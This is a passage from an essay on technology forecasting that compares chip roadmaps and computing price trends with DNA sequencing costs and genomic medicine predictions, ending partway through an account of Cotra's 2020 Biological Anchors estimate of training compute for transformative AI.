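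The industry also published a joint forecast, *The International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors* (2001), or ITRS. It predicted clock speeds of 6.7 GHz in 2007, 11.5 GHz in 2010 and 28.8 GHz in 2016 (Kahng 2002, *ITRS-2001 Overview*). Andrew Kahng, who chaired the group responsible for chip design, already thought that clock speeds could not keep doubling with each generation. About half of the past gain had come from dividing the work into smaller steps so that each clock cycle did less, and designers had nearly exhausted that method. The forecast allowed for this but was still far too high. It assumed that the voltage would fall from 1.2 volts in 2001 to 0.7 in 2007 and 0.4 in 2016.

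These figures were partly targets. Kahng mentioned a tension between "requirement" and "prediction", and the roadmap's contributors used the term "red brick" for a requirement that nobody yet knew how to meet. But a forecaster who read the table as a prediction would have been badly wrong. The Pentium 4 stopped at 3.8 GHz in 2004, and Intel cancelled a planned 4 GHz version. Intel's desktop chips still ran at less than 4 GHz in 2010. One of its 2024 chips can reach 6.2 GHz in short bursts, which is below the roadmap's figure for 2007.

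The forecasts of transistor counts were very accurate. The ITRS expected a high-performance processor to have 2.2 billion transistors in 2010, and Intel's largest server chip that year had 2.3 billion. Gelsinger's forecast of a billion was about right for a top desktop chip. The trillion operations a second he predicted also arrived on time, though unexpectedly in a graphics card. Nvidia's GTX 580 of 2010 could do about 1.6 trillion, while Intel's desktop processors fell well short. The card's 512 small processors ran at only about 1.5 GHz but worked at the same time.

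Transistor counts kept growing after clock speeds fell behind their earlier trend, which was fortunate for AI. A neural network consists mostly of multiplications that a computer can do in any order, so it benefits from many slow processors almost as much as from a few fast ones. A program in which each step has to wait for the one before gained much less from the extra transistors. In 2001, nobody could be sure whether AI would need faster clocks or more transistors. An AI forecaster who extrapolated clock speed that year would have been wrong by a factor of at least five within ten years, while one who extrapolated transistor counts would have done well.

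### How fast has computing been getting cheaper?

Grace (2017) found evidence that the price of computing was falling more slowly than AI forecasters usually assumed. The price had fallen tenfold about every four years over the previous couple of decades, but in the two best sources she could find, a tenfold fall was by then taking about twelve years. The sources were Wikipedia's figures for the theoretical speed of graphics chips and a collection of benchmark results from the software company PassMark.

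She described the search for data as "a real mess". The sources contradicted each other, and resolving one error usually revealed several more. Errors of up to a factor of 1,000 hardly show on a chart covering as long a period as Kurzweil's, but they would hide a few years' improvement, which may be only about threefold. Some of the prices she found were also much lower than the older trends implied, which is odd if progress had slowed. She suspected that the sources measured performance in incompatible ways, and presented the slowdown as tentative.

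Epoch AI's estimates fall between her two rates. The last column of the table shows how long a 1,000-fold improvement would take, which is the improvement needed in the earlier example to bring a $1 trillion computation within a $1 billion budget.

| Estimate | Doubling time | Tenfold gain | 1,000-fold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grace, the couple of decades before the slowdown | 1.2 years | 4 years | 12 years |
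| Grace, the years just before 2017 | 3.6 years | 12 years | 36 years |
| Epoch AI, graphics chips released 2006–2021 | 2.5 years | 8 years | 25 years |
| Epoch AI, AI chips bought 2023–2025 | 1.7 years | 6 years | 17 years |

The end of Dennard scaling probably explains much of the slowdown after 2000. According to the ITRS, the cost of each transistor or unit of memory had historically fallen by 25% to 30% a year, which halves it roughly every 2.2 years. Gelsinger found that clock speeds almost doubled every two years in the 1990s. Together, these trends would double the computing that a dollar buys about once a year. This matches the rate that Moravec found for the late 1990s and is close to the 1.2 years in Kurzweil's formula for 2000. Without the gain in clock speed, the doubling time would be about 2.2 years, not far from Epoch AI's estimate for 2006 to 2021. The calculation is rough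 because it ignores improvements in chip design, but it suggests that Moravec and Kurzweil mistook a temporary combination of two trends for a lasting acceleration.

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a set of charts last updated on 5 November 2026, still estimates that the performance per dollar of AI chips doubles every 1.7 years, a gain of 49% a year. The 90% confidence interval is wide, from 36% to 66% a year. The rate is similar over a longer period. Nvidia's GB300, from 2025, costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did in 2016 but is about 200 times as powerful, so its performance per dollar is 37 times as high, which is a doubling about every 1.7 years. However, Epoch AI's data on chip purchases stop at the end of 2025, so the estimate does not reflect the price rises of 2026.

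### How the measure changes the trend

The number format can matter more than anything else, as it did in judging whether the RTX 5090 met Kurzweil's forecast. Our World in Data counts operations on 32-bit numbers, but AI developers mostly use less precise numbers of 16 bits or fewer. In its newer estimate, Epoch AI multiplies the number of operations by the length of the numbers in bits, so doing twice as many operations on numbers half as long doesn't raise a chip's score.

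By Epoch AI's measure, Nvidia's H100, the leading AI chip of 2023, offered about 16 times as much computing per dollar in 2025 as the P100 had at its launch. The gain is only about twofold when calculated from Nvidia's published speeds for ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. Most of the difference comes from special circuits that multiply matrices of low-precision numbers at once. An AI forecaster should count these circuits, because a neural network spends most of its time on such multiplications. But there is little room left to gain speed by shortening the numbers, because chipmakers have already gone from 32 bits to 4 and only two more halvings are possible.

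Memory has improved more slowly than computing speed. According to Epoch AI figures reproduced by Longterm Wiki, the capacity and read speed of memory on AI chips each doubled about every four years, while computing speed doubled every 2.3 years. A chip that has to wait for data cannot reach its peak speed, so the usual price-performance figures exaggerate the gains for programs that move a lot of data. Gelsinger noticed the same problem in 2001, when processors had become 50 times faster in a decade but their connections to the rest of the computer had become less than ten times faster.

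The price of computing also depends on the chipmaker's profit margin. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025, Google's TPU v6e gave about 2.5 times as much computing per dollar as Nvidia's GB300. But Google designs the TPU itself and pays only for manufacturing, whereas Nvidia's customers also pay Nvidia's large margin. Companies that rent TPUs from Google pay Google's margin too. Most spending still goes to Nvidia, so a price war could make computing much cheaper without any engineering progress, and a shortage could keep prices high enough to hide several years of progress.

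For now, electricity costs less than the chip. An H100 draws up to 700 watts. Even if the rest of the server and the cooling double that, electricity at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour costs about 11 cents an hour. The chip costs about 74 cents an hour if the owner spreads a price of $26,000 over four years. If chips keep getting cheaper faster than they become more efficient, electricity will eventually limit how far the total cost can fall.

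### Prices in 2025 and 2026

Epoch AI puts the price of an H100 at $30,000 in 2023, $28,000 in 2024 and $26,000 in 2025. In July 2026, Spheron's *NVIDIA H100 GPU Price 2026* (2026) listed offers from $25,000 to $35,000. Asking prices collected by a company that rents out chips are weak evidence, but they suggest the H100 was no longer getting cheaper, even though much better chips had come out.

Rental prices show the change more clearly. According to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026), the price of renting an H100 on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. Most people in the market had expected rents for older chips to drop sharply as newer ones arrived. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, bases its figures on a monthly survey of more than 100 companies. It also helps to arrange some rentals, so it has a financial interest in the market,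 but later figures from other sources also suggest rising prices. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that in mid-October 2026 an index of actual transactions stood at $2.74 and the median advertised price was $3.53. IntuitionLabs found that Amazon's price for H100s booked in advance had risen from $5.19 to $5.97 since August. Prices that month thus varied more than twofold, depending on the seller and the contract.

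These rents imply a price for training compute. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second on 16-bit numbers. At 40% of that speed, which is fairly typical, 10²¹ FLOP takes about 700 hours on one chip. Renting the chip for that long would have cost about $1,200 in October 2025, $1,650 in March 2026 and $1,900 in October 2026. That is a rise of roughly 60% in a year, although the last price comes from a different index and may cover different kinds of contract.

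*Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (Sarı, 2026) compared advertised rental prices in October 2024 and November 2026. The median hourly price fell from $1.77 to $1.06 for the oldest chips, but rose from $1.35 to $1.60 for chips released from 2020 to 2023 and from $2.12 to $5.45 for the newest. Much of the increase for the newest chips reflects the arrival of better models, because three of the four models in that group were barely available, or not yet on sale, in October 2024.

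Memory prices rose far more than rents. TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets* cites an estimate that revenue from DRAM, the main type of computer memory, was 369% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, while shipments grew by only about 4%, so the average price must have risen about 4.5-fold. In the data that Farmer and Lafond used, memory became about 36% cheaper in an average year. An increase of this size is a shock of about five standard deviations, which is practically impossible under their model.

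Higher memory prices have a large effect on AI spending. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) estimates that memory and storage chips will take 47% of the big cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68% in 2027. It expects their total capital spending to grow by half in 2027. On those figures, all of that growth would go to memory and storage, and spending on everything else, including processors and buildings, would fall by about 9%. TrendForce does not expect prices to fall soon. Its forecasts for the four quarters of 2027, reported in EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026), add up to a further increase of between 8% and 31%.

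The downward trend therefore held until the end of 2025, and sped up, but in 2026 it stalled or reversed for many buyers. Suppose the price of all AI computing rose by 60% over the year, as the H100's rent did. At Epoch AI's rate it should have fallen by a third, so it would now be 2.4 times what the trend implies, which puts it a little over two years behind. This probably overstates the delay, because buyers can switch to newer chips that do more for each dollar. Even a two-year delay is short compared with the uncertainty about the threshold.

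SemiAnalysis attributes the price rise to demand for AI from customers who expected to gain much more from the computing than they paid for it. The rise did not mean that chip technology had stopped improving. Higher spending may eventually make chips cheaper through Wright's law, but new factories take years to build, and until then more demand means higher prices. Meanwhile, better methods continued to lower the cost of using AI. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score had fallen five- to tenfold a year.

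### The effort behind Moore's law

Steady exponential progress in chips has required more and more research. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) calculated an effective number of researchers by dividing the semiconductor industry's research spending by the wage of a highly skilled worker. Doubling the number of transistors on a chip every two years took 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in the early 1970s, so each researcher's contribution to the growth rate fell by about 7% a year.

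This counts against Kurzweil's assumption that a given amount of computing always produces the same amount of new knowledge. It also suggests that if the industry stopped hiring and improvements kept getting harder to find at the same rate, growth in transistor counts would slow gradually, falling to half its former pace in about 15 years. A forecaster who extrapolates Moore's law for 30 years therefore also assumes that research spending will keep growing for most of that time.

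Factories have become more expensive too. Rock's law, named after the early Intel investor Arthur Rock, holds that the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years. Gelsinger put the cost at well over $2 billion in 2001, which under Rock's law would have grown to more than $120 billion by 2025. A leading factory costs about $20 billion to $30 billion, so the cost has doubled every six or seven years instead. Even so, few companies can afford one. About two dozen companies made the most advanced chips in the early 2000s, but only TSMC, Samsung and Intel do now. A war, an earthquake or a bad investment decision affecting one of them could interrupt the trend for everyone.

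The trend also owed something to planning. More than 800 people contributed to the 2001 roadmap, which set out what the industry would need from makers of materials and equipment, and when. Kahng joked that the people steering it had looked mostly "in the rear-view mirror" and taken Moore's law as their destination. Companies based their targets on past progress and then spent whatever it took to meet them. This makes the trend more reliable as long as everybody can pay, but nobody can tell from past data when they will stop paying.

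People who expect the trend to continue can reply that it has outlasted many predictions of its end. Moravec's list of obstacles from the 1970s was an early example. The 1999 edition of the roadmap warned that by 2005 manufacturers might face many problems with no known solution at once, including the leaking insulation. Manufacturers overcame these problems with new materials. Gelsinger was confident about Moore's law only for about a decade, or until the smallest features reached 30 nanometres, and manufacturers have continued well beyond both.

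This record suggests that a list of unsolved engineering problems is weak evidence that Moore's law is about to end. Engineers have always faced such problems, and companies have strong reasons to solve them. But the warnings about heat were correct, and clock speeds never resumed their earlier growth. Designers found another use for the extra transistors, so the price of computing kept falling, but more slowly than before. A forecaster in 2000 who trusted the industry to overcome its difficulties, and assumed that computing per dollar would keep doubling every year, would have expected a 1,000-fold gain by 2010. At a doubling time of 2.5 years, the same gain takes until 2025.

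## DNA sequencing costs and the forecasts for genomic medicine

Computing got cheaper more slowly than many forecasters had expected, while the cost of reading DNA fell much faster. Sequencing a human genome cost about $95 million in 2001 and $525 in 2022. Scientists had predicted how easy genome sequencing would change medicine, and some gave dates. Their predictions can be used to test the last step of the forecasting argument, that a cheap input will transform a field, since nobody disputes that sequencing became cheap.

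### How to price a genome

A genome is the complete DNA of an organism. DNA is a chain of four kinds of chemical units, called bases, and their order carries the biological information. The human genome has about 3 billion bases. To sequence a genome, a laboratory breaks the DNA into short pieces, reads the order of the bases in each piece, and has a computer fit the readings together. Each reading contains errors, so the laboratory reads every base several times. The average number of readings per base is called the coverage.

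The US National Human Genome Research Institute has tracked costs at the sequencing centres it funds since 2001. It estimates the cost of a genome by multiplying the cost of a megabase (a million bases) of raw sequence by 3,000, for the size of the human genome, and by the coverage, which is the average number of times each base is read. In October 2007 a megabase cost $397 and the coverage was sixfold, so the estimate was about $7.1 million (397 × 3,000 × 6). This figure is for a hypothetical genome. The centres mostly sequenced other species until 2009, and a real project could cost more. The dog genome, which is similar in size to ours, cost about $30 million, compared with the series' estimate of $13.8 million per genome in late 2005.

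NHGRI's sequencing cost figures include wages, chemicals, overheads, initial data processing and part of the machines' price. They leave out quality control, project management and the development of new methods. They also leave out most of the analysis, which includes assembling the genome, finding where it differs from other people's and working out what the differences mean.

Wetterstrand and LoTempio point out in *The NHGRI Genome Sequencing Cost Curve* that the "$1,000 genome" pays for short reads that a computer aligns to an existing reference genome. The first reference cost between $500 million and $1 billion to produce. Hospitals also need better data than most researchers do. Comparing a patient's tumour with healthy tissue can take more than 90-fold coverage, three times what NHGRI has assumed since 2008.

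### The Carlson curve

In 2003 the physicist Rob Carlson compared progress in reading and writing DNA with Moore's law, and predicted that sequencing would improve at least as fast. Carlson (2022) recalls that Kurzweil began to cite the data, and that a 2006 article in *The Economist* established the name "Carlson curves". He took years to get comfortable with the name because the curves were data, not a law of the universe.

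The data support his caution. The halving time has varied from a few months to more than five years:

| Period | Cost per genome at the start | Cost at the end | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2001 – October 2007 | $95 million | $7.1 million | 1.6 years |
| October 2007 – October 2011 | $7.1 million | $7,700 | 5 months |
| October 2011 – April 2015 | $7,700 | $4,200 | 4 years |
| April 2015 – October 2015 | $4,200 | $1,250 | 3 months |
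| October 2015 – May 2022 | $1,250 | $525 | 5.3 years |

The big drop came in January 2008, when NHGRI's figures switched from Sanger sequencing, the method behind the first human genome, to machines that read millions of short pieces at once. The cost of sequencing a megabase fell from $397 to $15 in six months. But shorter pieces are harder to fit together, so NHGRI raised its assumed coverage from sixfold to thirtyfold, and the cost of a genome fell only about fivefold. The drop in 2015 came with a new system from Illumina, the leading manufacturer. Its chemistry had hardly changed, and the savings came from running many machines in parallel.

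Extending the trend of 2001 to 2007 would have given a forecast of $1.3 million per genome in October 2011, about 170 times the actual cost. In 2010 Physics Today reported that the cost seemed to be falling tenfold a year, which was close to the actual rate at the time. But extending the trend of 2007 to 2011 would have given a forecast of less than $1 by early 2017, when a genome still cost about $1,000. These changes in pace help explain why sequencing had the largest shocks of the 53 technologies that Farmer and Lafond tested.

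Carlson's own forecast did well. From October 2003 to 2022 the cost of sequencing fell about 76,000-fold, compared with about 630-fold if it had halved every two years. Since late 2015, however, sequencing has improved more slowly than Moore's law. NHGRI doesn't adjust its figures for inflation, but doing so would only shorten the latest halving time to a little over four years. Weak competition may partly explain the slowdown. In a post republished by SynBioBeta (2014), Carlson contrasted the steady pace of Moore's law with the uneven pace of sequencing, and thought Illumina was the main driver of the improvement and its main beneficiary.

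More recent prices are harder to compare. NHGRI's series still ended in 2022 as of November 2026, according to Our World in Data's *Cost per billion pairs of DNA sequencing*. Its last figures also cover much less sequencing, about 2 million megabases a quarter in early 2022, compared with 1.6 billion megabases in the three months to February 2020. Komadina, in *The Evolution of DNA Sequencing Costs*, reports that Illumina reached $200 a genome in 2023, and the manufacturer MGI had already announced a $100 genome in 2020. Companies don't necessarily count the same costs as NHGRI, so the decline may have sped up again, or the lower prices may only reflect a different definition of cost.

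### Predictions for 2010 and 2020

In June 2000, scientists announced a first draft of the human genome at the White House. President Clinton said genome science would "revolutionize the diagnosis, prevention, and treatment of most, if not all, human diseases". Craig Venter, who led a private sequencing effort, saw at least the potential to reduce cancer deaths to zero "during our lifetimes", according to WORLD's *Humbled science*. Neither gave a date that anyone could check within a decade or two.

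In *Has the revolution arrived?*, Francis Collins (2010), who led the public genome project, reproduced six predictions he had made in 2000 for 2010. He judged that all six had come true, "with some caveats". Two of them, that the US would ban genetic discrimination (which it did in 2008) and that access to genetic medicine would remain unequal, required no medical progress. A third, that many family doctors would begin to practise genetic medicine, is hard to reconcile with his admission in the same article that the genome project had not yet directly affected most people's health care.

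Whether the forecast came true also depends on which version one uses. Collins's list of forecasts for 2010 included predictive tests for a dozen conditions, and such tests did exist by then. In *Implications of the Genome Project for Medical Science*, adapted from a 2001 journal article, Collins, McKusick and Jegalian expected tests for "many common conditions" by the same year. By 2010 geneticists had found hundreds of DNA variants linked to common diseases, but most changed a person's risk so little that the tests predicted poorly.

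The predictions for 2020 were bolder. The four in the table come from the slides of a talk, Collins (2010), in *Perspectives on the Human Genome Project*. The adapted article also includes all but the one about diagnosing mental illness.

| Prediction for 2020 | Result |
|---|---|
| Doctors match cancer treatment to the mutations in each tumour | Partly right: routine for some cancers |
| Genetic tests guide the prescription of many drugs as standard practice | Mostly wrong: such testing is still fairly rare |
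| Gene-based drugs for diabetes, high blood pressure and other common diseases reach the market | Mostly wrong, with some successes such as new cholesterol drugs |
| Genetics transforms the diagnosis of mental illness | Wrong: psychiatrists still diagnose mainly from symptoms |

GEN, a biotechnology magazine, reviewed Collins's forecasts in 2021 and found them fairly accurate overall. Several of the experts it asked ran companies that sell sequencing or gene therapy, which may have made them generous. But one of the experts, an oncologist, said that although doctors routinely used many genetic markers to choose cancer drugs, most of the useful markers probably remained undiscovered and treatments were in short supply. *Precision medicine's rosy predictions haven't come true*, from the Center for Genetics and Society, was much harsher, and said that the transformation of medical care Collins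 had predicted for 2010 had not happened.

Collins did not derive his medical dates from a cost curve. According to GEN, he expected the $1,000 genome only by 2030. Illumina said it had reached that price in 2014, and NHGRI's own figure first fell below $1,000 in 2019. If GEN is right, sequencing became cheap 11 to 16 years earlier than he expected, while much of the medicine came later than he expected. That is strong evidence that the price of sequencing was not what delayed the medicine. In 2010 Collins told HealthDay that most of the revolution was still 10 to 20 years away, so the date for genomic medicine was slipping much as the dates for human-level AI had.

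### Why medicine moved more slowly

Finding an unusual letter in a DNA sequence does not show what it does. Laboratories often report a "variant of uncertain significance", a difference that may or may not be harmful. GEN cites a study in which a significant number of women with such variants in the breast cancer genes BRCA1 and BRCA2 had both breasts removed, which suggests that their surgeons had overestimated the risk. Cheaper sequencing also produces more results for specialists to explain, and in 2021 the United States had fewer than 5,000 genetic counsellors and about a quarter as many medical geneticists.

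Common diseases also turned out to involve far more genes than researchers had hoped. Collins, McKusick and Jegalian reported that researchers expected five to ten genes, and perhaps more, to contribute to diabetes. Collins's 2010 slides listed nine genes for type 2 diabetes as only the first nine, and later studies have linked hundreds of regions of the genome to the disease, each usually with a tiny effect. A doctor who finds one of these variants learns very little about the patient, unlike one who finds the single faulty gene that causes cystic fibrosis.

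Collins expected cheaper sequencing to reveal much of this "missing heritability", the part of inherited risk that the known variants could not explain. Sequencing more people does help researchers find rarer variants, but diet, age and chance still limit how well genes can predict disease. A better prediction is also useful only if the doctor can offer something different to people at high risk, and for most common diseases the advice to eat well and exercise is the same whatever a person's genes.

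Even a gene that clearly causes a disease is only a starting point for a drug. Chemists must find a molecule that affects it, and companies must show in trials that the molecule is safe and works in people. *Integration of microphysiological systems with computational and digital twin modeling*, a systematic review of drug-testing methods, reports that drug development takes 10 to 15 years and that only about 10% of the drugs that enter human trials win approval. On that timetable, a drug whose development began with the draft genome in 2000 would have reached patients between 2010 and 2015 if it succeeded. The predictions for 2010 therefore left almost no time for new drugs, however cheap sequencing became.

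Hospitals then have to adopt the result. Testing a patient's genes before prescribing a drug is fairly cheap, and most people carry at least one variant that affects how they respond to some medicine. But a specialist told GEN that the tests remained uncommon because clinicians often did not know how to act on the results and insurers did not always pay.

### Saving 5%

Simple arithmetic shows how little a cheap input can do for an expensive process. If an input makes up a share *s* of the total cost and becomes *k* times cheaper, then

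new total cost ÷ old total cost = 1 − s + s/k

Suppose a drug programme costs $2 billion and sequencing accounts for 5% of that, or $100 million. If sequencing becomes ten times cheaper, the programme saves $90 million. Further price cuts can save at most another $10 million, so the programme would still cost $1.9 billion even if sequencing were free. Computer engineers know the same formula as Amdahl's law, which gives the limit on how much faster a program can run when only part of it is sped up.

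Savings on other costs matter more. *The Millennia-Long Development of Drugs Associated with the 80-Year-Old Artificial Intelligence Story*, a review of drug discovery, puts the development stage, which follows the laboratory and preclinical work, at 50% to 58% of research and development costs. At 55%, this stage would cost $1.1 billion in the example. Cutting that by 10% would save the company $110 million, more than it could ever save on sequencing.

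The same formula gives a large saving when the input starts as the main expense. If a research project spends 90% of its money on sequencing, a hundredfold price cut makes the whole project about nine times cheaper. Another hundredfold cut saves only 8% of what is left, because by then nearly all the money goes on other things. Roughly this happened in the parts of genetics research that had consisted largely of sequencing and mapping. Collins recalled that his laboratory and others spent years and about $50 million finding the cystic fibrosis gene in 1989, and that by 2010 a good graduate student could do the same job in a few days.

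The arithmetic wrongly assumes that cheaper sequencing changes nothing else. A company can also use genetic data to choose better drug candidates. If 10% of the candidates that enter trials succeed, the company pays for ten sets of trials per approved drug. Raising the success rate to 20% would halve that number. So the potential value of sequencing to drug companies lies mostly in what they learn from it, which a cost-per-genome curve doesn't measure.

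### Eroom's law

Drug research gained many other cheap inputs between 1950 and 2010, including automated screening of large numbers of chemicals, better ways to see the structure of proteins, and computers to model them. Yet over the same period, the number of new drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research spending fell roughly 100-fold, halving about every nine years. In 2012, Jack Scannell and his colleagues named this trend Eroom's law ("Moore" spelled backwards).

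Scannell notes in *Eroom's Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D* that the number of drug approvals stayed at about 20 to 30 a year until around 2010, while spending on each drug kept growing. He attributes much of the decline in productivity to the industry's own success. When the patent on a good drug expires, cheap copies appear, and any new drug has to beat them. These copies made up about a third of American prescriptions in 1994 and now make up more than 90%. Companies therefore turn to diseases for which earlier research has failed, such as advanced Alzheimer's.

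They also lack good ways to test ideas for these diseases before trying them on people. Scannell argues that the accuracy of a test matters more than how many candidates a company can run through it. An animal model that picks out the drugs that work in humans is more useful than a machine that tests a hundred times as many chemicals against a bad model. Good models, such as infected animals for testing antibiotics, led to good drugs, which left less reason to keep using the models, while bad models can stay in use for decades. Researchers have also given up some fast but unethical methods from the 1950s and 1960s, when doctors often experimented on patients in ways that would now cause horror.

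Eroom's law is a rough measure. It counts a drug that slightly improves on an old one the same as a vaccine that ends a pandemic, and the FDA's standards have changed since 1950. It doesn't show that the cheaper inputs were useless, since productivity might have fallen further without them. Because most of the decline came before 2008, it is weak evidence about the effects of very cheap sequencing. But it does show that large gains in several inputs over sixty years did not prevent a large fall in output per dollar.

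The fall in drugs approved per dollar of research spending stopped around 2010. Annual approvals roughly doubled. Eglovitch (2026), in *CDER approved 46 novel drugs in 2025, half for rare diseases*, reports 50 in 2024 and 46 in 2025. *Costs of Drug Development and Research and Development Intensity in the US* found that the American drug industry's research spending, adjusted for medical price inflation, grew by about 26% between 2008 and 2019. On these figures, drugs per dollar rose perhaps 1.6-fold, which recovers little of the earlier 100-fold loss.

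Genetics contributed to the recovery. *Future prospects for human genetics and genomics in drug discovery* argues that better understanding of the causes of disease is increasingly responsible for the gains, first in rare diseases and cancer and more recently in common diseases. Scannell agrees about rare diseases, where researchers can often identify patients with the same faulty gene and build an accurate laboratory model of it. But he thinks genetics has been much less useful for common diseases, and the new drugs tend to have fewer eligible patients. The 2008 collapse in sequencing prices also came too late to have caused the recovery, because most drugs approved in the early 2010s had been in development for years.

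Since then the evidence has been mixed. *The pharmaceutical productivity gap* (2024) put the cost of a new drug above $3.5 billion and concluded that a lasting turnaround "remains elusive", largely because so many drugs fail late in trials. The consultancy Deloitte calculated that big companies' expected return on research had recovered to 7.0% in 2025, but would have been only 2.9% without the new class of obesity and diabetes drugs. The number of drugs in development roughly quadrupled, from 5,995 in 2001 to 23,875 in 2025, according to Fierce Biotech's *Biopharma R&D pipeline shrinks for 1st time in 30 years* (2026), but the number of approvals only about doubled.

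### What cheap sequencing made possible

New drugs are an incomplete measure of sequencing's value, because some of its most important uses, such as prenatal testing, don't involve making drugs. A pregnant woman's blood contains fragments of DNA from the placenta. A laboratory can sequence millions of these fragments and count how many come from each chromosome. A small excess from chromosome 21 suggests that the baby has Down's syndrome. If a test reads 10 million fragments of 50 bases each, or 500 megabases, the sequencing would have cost about $200,000 in October 2007, $45 in October 2011 and $3 in 2022 at NHGRI's prices. The first commercial tests appeared in 2011. Falling sequencing costs determined when the test became practical, although scientists still had to discover the placental DNA in the mother's blood and work out how to use it.

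Tumour profiling has changed treatment for many people with cancer, and some patients with rare diseases have finally received a diagnosis. The Mail & Guardian reported that James Lupski, a geneticist in Houston, sequenced his own genome and found the mutation behind his inherited nerve disease. Collins told Big Think that after ten minutes' thought he could list more than two dozen examples of benefits to patients, but admitted that most involved fairly rare conditions.

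Sequencing also changed how governments follow epidemics. Chinese scientists published the genome of the virus that causes COVID-19 in January 2020, and vaccine developers started work from it within days. Laboratories around the world then sequenced millions of samples, which let them spot new variants as they spread. The virus's genome has only about 30,000 bases, so even Sanger sequencing could have handled one, but laboratories needed cheap machines to sequence millions.

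The most surprising benefit of cheap sequencing may be its contribution to predicting protein structure. A protein is a chain that folds into a complicated shape, which largely determines what the protein does. AlphaFold 2, which DeepMind presented in 2020, predicts the shape partly by comparing the protein with its relatives in other species. Two positions in the chain that tend to change together during evolution probably touch when the protein folds. This comparison needs enormous databases of sequences, which cheap sequencing filled. Cheap sequences alone would not have been enough, because AlphaFold 2 also learned from well over 100,000 structures that researchers had worked out in laboratories over half a century.

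These uses are convincing evidence that cheap sequencing mattered. They support the original forecasts less well, because Collins's lists for 2010 and 2020 included tumour profiling but not the other three. Sequencing had its quickest effects where people could use the result almost directly, by counting fragments or comparing a virus with last month's samples, and slower effects where the sequence was the first step in a long project. A forecaster in 2000 could reasonably have predicted that a 100,000-fold fall in price would lead to something important, but could not have told from the cost curve which uses would come first.

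### Comparing sequencing with computing

NHGRI's price for a genome excludes the cost of interpreting it, just as a figure for FLOP/s per dollar excludes the cost of finding a program worth running. In both fields, the input reached a long-awaited price before people knew how to get everything they wanted from it. Large organisations could afford Moravec's 100 trillion operations a second years before anyone had AI to match, and the $1,000 genome did not make genomic medicine routine.

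But AI developers have been able to substitute computing for understanding in a way that doctors can't. Training a larger neural network on more data often makes it better at many tasks, whereas a doctor would learn almost nothing new from sequencing the same patient's genome a thousand times. Sequencing more people helps researchers, but they still have to work out which variants cause disease and what to do about them.

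Computing is also one of the largest costs of developing an advanced AI model, so cheaper computing saves far more than the 5% in the drug example. Developers can test a change to a model in hours or weeks, then release it without a clinical trial. Genomic medicine is therefore too pessimistic a comparison for the step from cheap computing to working AI.

It is a better guide to the step after that, at least in fields where progress depends on experiments with people. In the early 2020s, Scannell expected AI to have only a modest effect on the productivity of drug research in the near term, because it helped most with chemistry, which rarely held projects back, and because the data on poorly understood diseases were too unreliable to train on. AI has become much more capable since then, and it may get around the second problem by designing better experiments or picking better candidates.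 If it doubled the success rate in trials, it would halve the number of trials behind each approved drug, but each of those drugs would still have to spend years in trials.

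## The Biological Anchors report of 2020 and its critics

Moravec and Kurzweil estimated how much computing it would take to run a human-like mind. By 2020 the main expense in AI was training models, so forecasters needed a threshold based on training instead. That year Open Philanthropy asked Ajeya Cotra, one of its researchers, to estimate when human-level AI would arrive, according to Scott Alexander's *Biological Anchors* on Astral Codex Ten.

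In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (TAI means transformative AI), Cotra (2020) narrowed the question to when some project could afford to train a single transformative model, meaning one that could make the economy grow about ten times as fast. She estimated how much compute it would take to train such a model with 2020 methods, then forecast how cheaper chips, bigger budgets and better methods would make the training affordable.

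### From the brain to a training run

A biological anchor is a quantity from nature used as the starting point for an estimate. Cotra used six, and her main ones start from the computing power of the human brain. Her colleague Joseph Carlsmith had estimated that the brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the junctions between neurons, and that each passes 0.1 to 2 signals a second, for a total of 10¹³ to 2 × 10¹⁵ signals a second. Nobody knows how many operations a computer would need to do the work of one signal. Cotra's central figure for the whole brain was 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, 100 times Moravec's 1988 estimate, ten times his 1998 estimate and a twentieth of Kurzweil's.

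She then multiplied by ten, since engineers rarely match evolution's efficiency. The AI researcher Paul Christiano had compared machines with their natural counterparts and found that the machines typically used 10 to 1,000 times as much energy. Cotra therefore expected a transformative model to do about 10¹⁶ FLOP per "subjective second", the time the model takes to process what a person would process in a second. Epoch AI explains that a subjective second for a language model is about three or four words.

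The next step is to estimate the size of the model. A neural network stores what it has learned in parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Existing networks did between 1 and 100 operations per parameter each time they ran, and Cotra thought that 0.1 to 10 runs a second would be enough to keep up with human reading speeds and reaction times. At 10¹⁶ FLOP per second, these ranges imply between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ parameters, and she settled on 3 × 10¹⁴.

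Larger networks also need more training examples. Cotra assumed that the number of examples needed is proportional to the number of parameters raised to the power of 0.8, so a network ten times larger needs about six times as many. She estimated that a model of this size would need roughly 10¹³ examples.

What she found hardest to estimate was how long each example would last. Her term for this is the effective horizon length, meaning how much experience the model needs before it is clear whether a change has made it better or worse. A model that predicts the next word finds out almost immediately, while one that learns to run a company might have to wait years. The full calculation is

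training compute = FLOP per subjective second × seconds per example × number of examples

With a horizon of 32 seconds, this comes to 10¹⁶ × 32 × 10¹³, or about 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP. Cotra's figure for that horizon is 10³¹, probably because she multiplied ranges of values instead of single middle values.

### Seconds or years?

Cotra's argument for a long horizon starts from how slowly neural networks learn. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, was trained on about 3,000 years' worth of reading and was still much less useful than a person at almost any job involving language. Cotra thought a transformative model would have to learn new skills as efficiently as people do, and that developers would have to train this ability into it. Evolution presumably produced the same ability in animals by selecting the better learners in each generation. If developers also needed about the length of an animal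 generation to tell which of two models learned better, each training example would last months or years.

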